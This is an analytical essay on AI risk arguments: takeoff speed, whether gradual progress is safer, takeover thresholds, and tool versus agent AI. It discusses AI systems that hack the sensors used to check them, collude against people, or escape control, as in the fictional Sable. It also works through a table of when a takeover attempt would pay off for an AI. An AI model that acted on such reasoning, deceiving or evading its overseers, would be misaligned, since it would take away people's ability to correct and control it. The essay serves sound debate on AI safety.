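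The agreement with staff reports is also weak evidence. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that mistake, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them, but people can also spend a lot of time on AI-written code they didn't need.

The larger doubt is whether the speedup would compound. Cotra's own argument implies that researchers need ever more help just to keep progress at its new pace. For progress to speed up again, AI's help has to grow faster than research gets harder, and experiments still need chips. The evidence that AI has sped up progress also comes mostly from well-specified tasks, and automating the rest of research may depend on judgment that current models are worse at.

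### Doubling without exploding

METR's finding answers much of Grace's objection. She asked for evidence that the feedback loop is fast, and a company making nearly two years of progress in one year, mostly because of its own AI, is such evidence. This makes it harder to group the loop with most other technologies that help to improve themselves.

This speedup isn't a discontinuity, though. Two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic about one year ahead of its old trend, while AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate jump, and no single model is responsible for the gain. If the pace doubled every year, Anthropic would be more than ten years ahead of the old trend after three years, but even that could happen through a long series of models, each only slightly better than the last.

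A doubling of speed also doesn't show that an explosion has started, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can double the pace too. The strength of the loop is *g*, the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three numbers. If hiring and new chips speed up progress by some amount, the better AI that results adds *g* times that amount, then *g*² times, and so on. When *g* is below 1, the total speedup is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original amount. With *g* = 0.5, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and it stays at that pace as long as companies keep adding people and chips at the usual rate. The estimate of 9% per ECI point makes *g* about 0.6, which would make progress about 2.4 times as fast.

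But progress would approach that pace gradually, so a doubling within a year could also be an early stage of something larger. A year of data isn't enough to tell the two apart, and informed people still disagree a great deal. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gives an explosion before 2029 a chance of over 50%.

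Measurements over the next year or two should help settle whether the loop is above the threshold. If it is below, the pace at Anthropic should level off at perhaps two or three times its old rate unless the company finds much more compute. If it is above, the pace should double again, in less time than the first doubling took.

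## Whether gradual progress removes the danger

AI progress has sped up without a sudden jump, at least on existing measures. If that continues, AI could still become far more capable than humans within a few years, so sceptics need a reason to think a gradual route is safer than a sudden one. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He supported more work on AI safety, but thought the classic arguments, mainly Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers depended on them.

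### A brain in a box

Garfinkel thinks those arguments assume that AI develops in a particular way. For years, AI systems do narrow jobs, such as recognising images, and the world hardly changes. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as good as a person at nearly everything. He calls this the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing the term from Yudkowsky. Soon afterwards, the system improves itself and becomes far more capable than humans.

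Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished two jumps in this story. "Sudden emergence" is the jump from unimportant systems to a human-level one, and "explosive aftermath" is the jump from there to something radically more capable. He thought people had argued for the explosive aftermath at length but had mostly taken sudden emergence for granted. He couldn't remember anything in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that defended sudden emergence against a smoother alternative.

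In Garfinkel's smoother alternative, AI takes on more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. Each system improves faster at some tasks than at others, so by the time one can do everything a person can, it may have been much better than people at most tasks for a while. Many other powerful AI systems would also exist by then. Garfinkel points out that one system could contribute more to AI research than all the others combined only if some large jump had already happened.

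*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. It also argues that Lempel should have pressed him harder on why a narrow AI that was good at programming AI wouldn't quickly produce a human-level one. Garfinkel had answered that applied science involves many tasks, from designing chips to building the factories that make them. AI would automate these a few at a time, so science wouldn't suddenly become automatic in any one year. That answer works better for chips than for software, because an AI company can improve its software without building a factory. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that automating part of the work has already sped up progress a great deal.

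Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that the world would eventually start to change radically faster. If it did, he put the chance of the transition taking two years or less below 5%. He also said that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened.

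Steady progress can go further than that last inference allows. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, and ten years of doubling at METR's long-run rate would raise it to nearly twelve working years. METR's tasks leave out much of what people do, so human labour wouldn't necessarily become irrelevant, but the change would be enormous even without a sudden jump.

### Why smooth progress might help

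People can extrapolate a steady trend and prepare for what is coming, but Garfinkel admits that this may not be enough. People saw climate change coming and still haven't dealt with it properly, though they would surely be worse off if the climate had changed overnight.

He also expects safety problems to appear first in weaker systems, where mistakes do limited damage. Developers can test fixes on those systems and replace the ones that stop working as capabilities improve. They will have help from AI tools that don't exist yet. If capabilities improve continuously, he would be surprised if safety techniques didn't carry over at all.

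Commercial pressure should push in the same direction. Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its developers reward it only for removing dust, it may rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so the developers have to teach it what people care about before they can sell it. He therefore rejects the idea that AI will get steadily smarter while a separate team races to work out what goals to give it.

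Gradual progress also makes some disasters less likely. AI Impacts notes that two of the outcomes people plan for arguably require a large discontinuity: a single deployment that decides everything, and one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a big enough lead to take control of the world.

Lempel objected that an AI clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to give no warning. Garfinkel replied that people should see clumsy deception well before they see skilful deception. He recalled a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be handling the object.

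The gripper's trick is easy to discover because anyone can look at the scene from another angle. Garfinkel's argument depends on developers having a similar way to check their systems, and for many valuable tasks they may not have one. He accepts that a system that plans cities, for example, is harder to judge, and that developers might gradually give such a system terrible goals without noticing.

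### Where trial and error runs out

Trial and error takes time. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate that Faisal cites, then a law that takes two years to draft and pass will come into force when AI can handle tasks about a hundred times longer than it could when drafting began. Continuous progress makes the change easier to predict, but legislators still have to act on the prediction.

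*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that a gradual takeoff may also come sooner. If AI increasingly speeds up research on the way to human level, progress during those years is faster than in the brain-in-a-box story, so the gradual path reaches human level first, assuming the research is equally difficult either way. The post also argues that the old case for self-improvement never established that there would be a jump, because it didn't address what happens before AI is better than people at AI research. Someone can therefore reject sudden emergence and keep most of the reasons for expecting a fast takeoff.

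Hidden faults are a more serious problem for Garfinkel's argument than lack of time. In a 2022 reply to Grace's essay, the alignment researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein say they think trial and error will quite likely fail too early. For example, an AI might hack the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. If developers train it on human approval, it gets as much reward for hacking the sensors as for doing the job well. Collecting more human judgments doesn't help, because people looking at the same false readings will make the same mistake.

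A made-up example shows how this could mislead a careful developer. Suppose a system has 50 obvious faults and 50 hidden ones that look fine to inspectors. Inspectors catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the hidden ones. The first inspection finds 50 faults, and the developer fixes them all, which leaves 5 obvious faults and 45 hidden ones. The second inspection finds only 9. The number of faults found has fallen by 82%, but the number of faults in the system has fallen by only half, and 90% of those left are hidden.

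A long record of finding and fixing problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, unless developers also know how many problems they miss. This doesn't mean that advanced AI will have many hidden faults.

### Losing control without a takeover

Christiano, who helped popularise the idea of gradual takeoff, never thought it made AI safe. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways things could go wrong slowly. In one, AI becomes very good at improving what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and society gradually loses the ability to pursue what people actually want, such as safety. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well while this serves them, until a crisis causes many of them to fail at once.

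In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, that reason gets weaker. Each step could be legal and profitable, and nobody would have to intend the result.

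The early warnings Garfinkel describes may not help much here, because there might never be an alarming event to learn from. It may also be unclear who should respond. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says gradual takeoff offers many opportunities to affect what happens but "no real locus of control" from which to do it.

A critic of Jenner and Treutlein doubted that this kind of future would be so bad. People already deal with companies and governments that are cleverer than they are, and sometimes get cheated, but they live much better than people did in the Stone Age, when individuals had more direct control. One of the two replied that the benefits might rise and then fall. Pursuing profit or popularity has mostly been good for people so far, but pursuing them far more effectively might not be. For example, AI might become superhumanly persuasive at selling things. Other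 AI might protect customers or write honest reviews, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to offset the persuasion.

The critic conceded that a lot of value could be lost. If people end up living slightly better than they did in 2022 but permanently lose control of the future, someone who cares mainly about the vast amount of good the future could contain might consider that almost as bad as extinction. Most other people would presumably much prefer it to extinction. Gradual loss of control is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks an existential catastrophe requires a sudden jump, but it is a weaker argument for the outcome in the basic case, a future about as bad as an empty universe.

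### A moving target

Grace doubts that an AI only somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower everyone else. Jenner and Treutlein think this is the wrong comparison. They expect people to keep building stronger systems until some can disempower humanity, so it doesn't matter much whether the first superhuman system can.

Jenner and Treutlein give two reasons to expect people to keep giving AI harder tasks. Some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are extremely difficult. Competition also makes easier things difficult. If one party uses a powerful AI to place its election advertisements, the other party has to win against an opponent with that advantage. They argue that people will eventually want AI to do things that are harder than taking over the world.

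They agree that nobody would knowingly build a system that would cause a disaster. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that trial and error will fail, either because people don't notice that things are going badly or because safety methods stop working above some level of capability.

The critic's main objection was that the capability needed for a takeover rises over time. Some possible AI could surely take over the world of 2022, but by the time anyone builds it, people will have better defences, more experience of controlling AI, and other AI systems on their side. The critic compared this to the history of weapons. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat an army of that period. But no single soldier today could conquer even a small city, because everyone else's weapons improved too. Soldiers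 who want to seize power have to persuade many others to join them, and coups often fail because the plotters can't trust one another.

Much may therefore depend on whether AI systems would cooperate with each other against people. Copies of the same model might find that much easier than human plotters do. The critic noted that this makes it unclear whether training AI to be more cooperative is a good idea.

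Jenner and Treutlein accepted that the original reply hadn't dealt with this well. They answered that AI will probably improve much faster than people get better at handling it. That leaves AI helpers as the main hope, and they didn't think anyone yet knew how to make those helpers reliable enough.

Relative speed matters more here than smoothness. Suppose, for illustration, that a single scale measures capability, that a takeover today would require a thousand times the capability of the strongest AI, and that AI's capability doubles every four months.

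| How fast the requirement rises | When AI catches up |
|---|---|
| Not at all | After about 3 years |
| Doubles every six months | After about 10 years |
| Doubles every four months | Never |

Progress is gradual in all of these cases, but people stay safe only in the last one. Jenner and Treutlein are right that the margin by which the first superhuman system surpasses humans does very little to determine whether people stay safe. But they haven't shown that AI will catch up with its opponents, because continued progress in AI also strengthens the defenders.

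They also conceded that humanity doesn't need to reach perfect safety. A 1% risk of catastrophe every year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the total stays below 2%, however long people keep building AI.

### The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The same disagreement came up again in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. They argue that humanity will fail to make a superintelligence safe because it gets only one real attempt, whereas engineers normally solve hard problems by learning from their failures.

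In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a fast takeoff, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and doesn't defend. She thinks people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick. She also noted that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the philosopher William MacAskill also accused the book of relying on a discontinuity. Mowshowitz thinks both of them are wrong about this, though he agrees that the years in between are a major source of hope.

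Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, answers that the book's fictional disaster was deliberately written without an intelligence explosion. The AI in the story, Sable, can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. A commenter on *More Was Possible* adds that Sable decides against rapid self-improvement because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

Collier replied that her wording had been too strong, but that the story still contains a radical break. Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out how to escape their control. A defender of the book pointed out that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but weren't capable enough to act on them. Rob Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares based the overnight run on the behaviour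 of OpenAI's o3, so they were describing a kind of step that AI companies already take regularly.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an attempt. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. People would learn a lot about deflecting it from earlier space missions, but they would still get only one attempt. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general will eventually be able to win, and earlier tests of his loyalty may not show what he will do then.

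The example of the general is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual progress alone removes the danger. But it leaves out the other armies the ruler could also be raising. Collier similarly says that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success depends on what everyone else can do. She thinks AI could be better than human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over, partly because some plans, such as engineering a new disease, would probably need many slow experiments.

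Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out a step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. To support the broader claim in their title, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show either that the world will still look much the same when superintelligence arrives or that the differences won't matter. Shlegeris thinks they rely on the second claim and say almost nothing to support it. He expects people by then to have much stronger AI to help them and much more experience of AI doing things they didn't intend.

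Bensinger answers that current safety work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. He compares the extra time from slow progress to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. MacAskill replied in the comments that he still saw no case for being so confident that everything people might do, including with AI's help, would be insufficient. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%, depending on the definition. He doesn't expect a slow transition, though, and his best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year.

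The critics seem right that gradual progress weakens the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it doesn't seem to remove the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a sudden jump to argue that superintelligence might kill everyone, and MacAskill, Collier and Shlegeris all take that possibility seriously. To show that it certainly will, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason why practice on weaker systems would be nearly worthless. A sudden jump would be one such reason, but without it they need a separate argument that the lessons won't carry over.

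### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Diffusion is usually slow. Electric power took around forty years to make factories much more productive, largely because owners had to reorganise the factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the diffusion of AI to take decades too, particularly in areas where mistakes are dangerous, so its effects on the world could be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly.

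Slow adoption is a better reply to gradual loss of control than to a takeover. Institutions can't come to depend on AI that they haven't adopted, and each year of delay gives people another chance to change course. But an AI that escaped its developers wouldn't need a hospital or a government department to adopt it first. AI companies are also among the quickest to use their own products, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow the feedback loop in AI research. Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. If banks and power companies take ten years to adopt better security, attackers with the newest AI will face old defences for most of that time.

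### What each side would have to show

Lawfare's review of the book lists three open questions that the risk of extinction depends on, including what happens before the first superhuman system. To answer that question optimistically, Garfinkel's side would have to show that developers can find faults that a system hides, and that fixes developed on weaker systems still work on systems that could win a conflict with people. It would also need evidence that defenders will adopt the tools AI makes possible. Showing that visible failures are becoming rarer wouldn't be enough.

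Those who think gradual progress leaves the danger in place would have to show that hidden faults survive serious attempts to find them, or that AI's ability to take control grows faster than everyone's ability to prevent it. Either would establish a substantial risk. Anyone who claims that catastrophe is nearly certain also has to explain why no combination of monitoring, AI assistance and extra time would prevent it.

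Bensinger challenges people who hope AI will solve alignment to say in advance what result would convince them that it isn't working, and how early they would get that result. This seems fair, and pessimists should have to answer the same question. In one possible test, some researchers would plant hidden faults in a series of increasingly capable models, and others would try to find them. Garfinkel's view would look better if the searchers kept up as the models improved, and worse if they fell steadily behind. Bensinger could still object that none of those models was in a position to win against humanity.

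## Whether useful AI needs strong goals

The other disputed assumption in the basic case is that superhuman AI systems will have goals. If people could get most of what they want from AI without building systems that pursue goals, a fast takeoff would be much less frightening. Holden Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed a way to do this. Grace makes the more modest claim that the systems people buy may pursue goals too weakly to be dangerous.

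### Tool AI

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made his proposal in 2012 as part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example, Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

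Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the answer to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and saw no reason why they couldn't do the same with a very general AI. A tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't programmed to make the result happen.

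*Tools versus agents* describes an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but a person who saw both would choose the second.

This protection works only if people understand the plans. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary of a plan might leave out a serious drawback or describe the plan as attractively as possible. People also check less carefully as they come to trust a tool.

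*Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan the company could carry out with its own resources. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at carrying out plans than any employee, so the best plan could be to let the AI run things. The company can refuse, but its competitors might not. Karnofsky accepted that a programmer could probably turn a tool into an agent by adding a simple loop. His proposal therefore gave careful people a way to use AI safely but did little to stop others from building agents.

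### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people pictured advanced AI too much like a mind, and he expected it to look more like an economy of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's main example of how an AI could have broad knowledge without broad ambitions is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is still to turn one text into another and then stop. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, they penalize any computation it spends on other things.

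He applied the same reasoning to AI research. Developing an AI system involves many separate tasks, such as interpreting what a customer wants, suggesting designs and testing them. AI can automate these one at a time, and progress can speed up greatly without any system rewriting itself. People could then ask for new services as they needed them. Some of those services would be agents, but as products with particular jobs.

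AI that gives advice is a harder case. If developers score an adviser on results, they reward it for manipulating clients, because advice achieves nothing if clients ignore it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client adopts it. If an honest description persuades 50% of clients and a misleading one persuades 90%, they earn 5 and 9 points on average. Drexler proposes scoring advice on what would happen if the client followed it. Both descriptions then earn 10 points, so misleading the client gains nothing. He admits that competition may still favour advisers whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

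Drexler also doubted that competition would force people to hand over their most important decisions to AI. An army might let AI control a missile defence system because a human would react too slowly. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow time for people to consider an AI's advice, so there is less to gain from letting AI make them.

He didn't think this made AI safe. Services could help bad actors, and they could make dangerous agents easier to build. He also expected specialised systems to do specialised jobs, but companies now use one general language model for translation, programming and medical questions. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models made general agents more accessible than he had thought. He still saw no compelling reason to want such agents, but thought people would probably develop them.

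### Scientist AI

Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to keep goals out of the core of the system altogether. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could do nothing except estimate probabilities. It would work roughly like this:

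1. A world model proposes theories that might explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to theories that are simple.
2. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true, taking all the theories into account.
3. When another AI proposes an action, the system estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the figure is too high.

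Considering several theories makes the system more cautious. Suppose one theory has 70% of the weight and implies a 1% chance that some action will cause harm, while another has 30% and implies a 40% chance. The combined estimate is 12.7%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate the chance at 1% and might allow the action.

Training such a system could give it goals by accident. Developers train today's chatbots to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers people like, so a chatbot might pick up human drives or learn to please. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two changes to avoid this. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the system treats what people say as something to explain rather than something to copy. Training would also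 never reward the system for the consequences of its answers.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite its guardrail. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Very few possible predictors do this, and the training never directly rewards it.

The chance of disaster depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a disaster requires 20 wrong answers, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong in the necessary direction. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 is one in 10²⁰. If a single flaw in the system's picture of the world causes all 20, the chance could be close to one in ten. The proof covers only dangerous patterns that would arise by accident, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes. Nobody has yet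 finished a method for labelling the training data.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, adds that the argument doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that a user could build one by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent with some goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. The combination would behave as if it had goals, even though the predictor had none. They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, and say that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

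Scientist AI is the most careful of these proposals because it explains how a capable system might avoid acquiring goals during training. But like Karnofsky's proposal, it protects only people who choose to use it as intended.

### How much goal-directedness buyers want

Grace's argument doesn't depend on developers choosing a special design. She starts with a thermostat, which keeps a room at 68 degrees in a very simple way. A better one might also open and close the windows, and a still better one might look for good deals on insulation. A far more advanced system might pay for research, influence the owner's culture and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees.

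Only the far end of this range resembles a utility maximiser. Grace thinks there may be a lot of room near the other end for weak pseudo-agents, which don't look for new ways to achieve an outcome.

Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. One rule might be to move north if it is in the hallway, and another to raise its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. With enough good rules, the house gets tidy. But the robot never works out how to make the house tidy, so it has no reason to discover that it could lock the family out. It also has no tendency to become a more consistent agent, unless some rules happen to make it change itself.

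The example shows that useful behaviour doesn't have to come from a search for the best way to reach a goal. It is less convincing as a model of very capable AI, because the number of possible situations doubles with each yes-or-no fact that matters. Twenty such facts about the house give about a million situations, and 40 give about a trillion. A neural network can cover many situations with one general pattern, but the more unfamiliar the situations it handles well, the less it resembles a list of reflexes. Grace guessed in 2022 that existing systems were closer to the reflex-based kind, and added that they weren't the main concern.

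Grace also doubts that buyers would pay for the most goal-directed systems. If a utility maximiser with slightly wrong goals would be catastrophic, a less extreme version should often do annoying or expensive things for the same reason. Customers would notice and prefer a system that achieved somewhat less but behaved more predictably. She points out that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who try to help the company in ways nobody foresaw.

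This is a good reply to the argument that market pressure leads all the way to utility maximisation, because maximisers are bad products for the same reason they are dangerous. Grace allows that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. For example, a firm might be happy with an agent that won it contracts by misleading other firms.

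People may not need agents for the most important jobs, either. Grace thinks agents have an advantage in brief, fast tasks, where repeatedly going back to a tool is a nuisance. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries than someone who needs a calculator, but they probably won't choose a better mortgage, because anyone will get out a calculator for that. Scientists with very good tools might do about as well as an AI agent on a large research project. If the difference is small, people may prefer the tools because they don't trust the agent.

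### Short-term goals

Even a utility maximiser has little reason to take over the world if it cares only about the near future. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI with very long-term goals.

Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals lasting a few years would be enough. They think a sufficiently capable AI could take over in less than a year, so taking over might be the most natural way to achieve something within the next few years.

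Suppose, for example, that an AI earns one point a day by doing its job. It could instead spend 300 days trying to take over, earning nothing during that time. If it succeeds, it then earns 100 points a day until its deadline. If it fails, people shut it down and it gets nothing.

| Deadline | Points from doing the job | Points after a successful takeover | Chance of success that makes the attempt worthwhile |
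|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 | 0 | None |
| 1 year | 365 | 6,500 | Over 5.6% |
| 2 years | 730 | 43,000 | Over 1.7% |
| 10 years | 3,650 | 335,000 | Over 1.1% |

The danger depends mainly on whether the deadline is longer than a takeover would take. Once it is well past that point, extending it further makes little difference. Jenner and Treutlein are therefore right that goals don't have to stretch over centuries to be dangerous. But a deadline of a few weeks would still give good protection unless AI could take over extremely quickly.

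The calculation also assumes that the AI compares every option by its expected score. A weak pseudo-agent with a ten-year job might never consider a takeover. A long job also doesn't always involve a long-term goal. A system that watches for cheap flights for ten years might run the same short search every morning.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools. The first is economic. If a human takes up half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, so removing the human becomes more valuable as the AI gets faster. Humans may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people contributed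 a lot by choosing between the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The second reason is that being able to choose actions can make an AI more intelligent. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,024 possibilities, and every higher dose is also toxic. She may need about a thousand tests if she has to choose them all in advance, but only ten if she can choose each one after seeing the last result, because each test then rules out half of the remaining doses. An AI that chooses its own experiments, training examples and sources of information can gain in a similar way. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

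Both points are sound, but they support a fairly mild kind of agency. Choosing the next dose to test takes much less agency than pursuing a goal in the wider world. Someone who works in high-frequency trading replied to Gwern that the industry has some of the most autonomous AI in use but tightly limits what these systems can do. The argument about intelligence also leaves out safety, since an agent that could behave like a tool won't necessarily do so when its owner wants it to.

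Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't make AI docile just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. If so, buyers can't simply choose any point on the range from thermostat to maximiser. Someone who wants an AI that can finish difficult jobs may have to accept one that keeps trying when it shouldn't. Experiments on language models provide some evidence about this, and the argument that capable systems become more coherent is a theoretical reason to expect it.

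### Do new routes have to be dangerous?

Jenner and Treutlein avoid the question of what happens inside the system by using "goal-directed" in the behavioural sense. They accept that a system can drive a car from one place to another in this sense without being dangerous. Their argument is about much harder objectives:

1. People will want AI to achieve things that all of humanity currently can't.
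2. A system that reliably achieves such a thing must find new ways to do it.
3. Most of these new ways include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably avoid those steps when the objective is hard enough.

The second step is almost true by definition, but an achievement can be new without requiring a new method. Suppose chemists know how to test a molecule on a computer in one minute and want to test ten billion of them. One computer would need about 19,000 years. An AI that made the same test a million times faster would finish in about a week, which nobody could do before.

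The danger from an AI system depends on the actions available to it as well as on how original it is, so a surprising method can be harmless. AlphaGo beat the best human players partly with moves that experts didn't expect, but every move just placed a stone on the board. A new mathematical proof may use ideas nobody has had before, but the worst outcome is that the proof is wrong.

The third step is more plausible for some objectives than for others. Preventing all diseases would require running trials, building factories and persuading billions of people to accept treatment, so almost any plan would involve acquiring resources and influence. But companies and governments also acquire these things, by buying them or asking for them, so such a plan isn't automatically a plan to take control. Jenner and Treutlein also discuss the objective of stopping anyone else from ever building an AI that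 destroys the world. It is hard to see how to do that without a great deal of power over other people. They say their view of how hard such objectives are rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

Even if most successful plans are dangerous, an AI may still be unlikely to choose a dangerous one. Suppose 1,000 plans would work and 900 of them are dangerous. If training and monitoring rule out 99% of the dangerous plans and 10% of the safe ones, 9 dangerous plans and 90 safe ones remain. A random choice from these would be dangerous about 9% of the time, which is still far too high for a plan that could affect everyone. The choice also wouldn't be random. If the remaining dangerous plans look better than the safe ones because their drawbacks are well hidden, a system that searches for the best-looking plan will tend to choose them.

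The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth step. New routes make existing checks less reliable because people have less experience of what can go wrong. That is a good reason to worry, but a weaker claim than saying new routes are dangerous in themselves. The argument also depends on whether developers can find hidden faults, as does Garfinkel's optimism about gradual progress.

Jenner and Treutlein also apply their argument to people who use tools. They treat a person and an AI as one goal-directed system if the AI only suggests plans and the person carries them out. This is fair if "goal-directed" is meant in the behavioural sense, since the pair may reliably achieve an objective that the person couldn't achieve alone.

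But the pair differs from an independent agent because the person already has human values and can reject a plan that involves killing people. A bad outcome requires the person either to want it or to miss something important about the plan. People could easily miss something in a plan that is too complicated to understand, so the danger from new routes remains. Tools do remove one part of the basic case, because a tool with no goals of its own won't resist when its user notices the mistake and stops. People who want power for themselves could also use tools to get it, but that is a different risk from losing control to AI.

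### The market in late 2026

Companies now sell agents to ordinary consumers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 for people who paid $100 a month, and opened them to its $20 plan on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI says it could lower the price because its models had become more efficient. One of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

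Meta's rival assistant, Muse, is free. Forlini calls it popular, and *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has presented it as comparable to Instagram and WhatsApp.

Agents are also well established in programming. OpenAI launched its coding tool, Codex, in May 2025, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before.

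Gwern predicted this better than Karnofsky, who thought that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. Karnofsky wanted to keep answering a question separate from acting on the answer, but the two steps have proved easy to join. Dots are a feature of ChatGPT, so the same product can do both. Grace had imagined a future in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Instead, the largest companies compete to sell assistants that act for their users.

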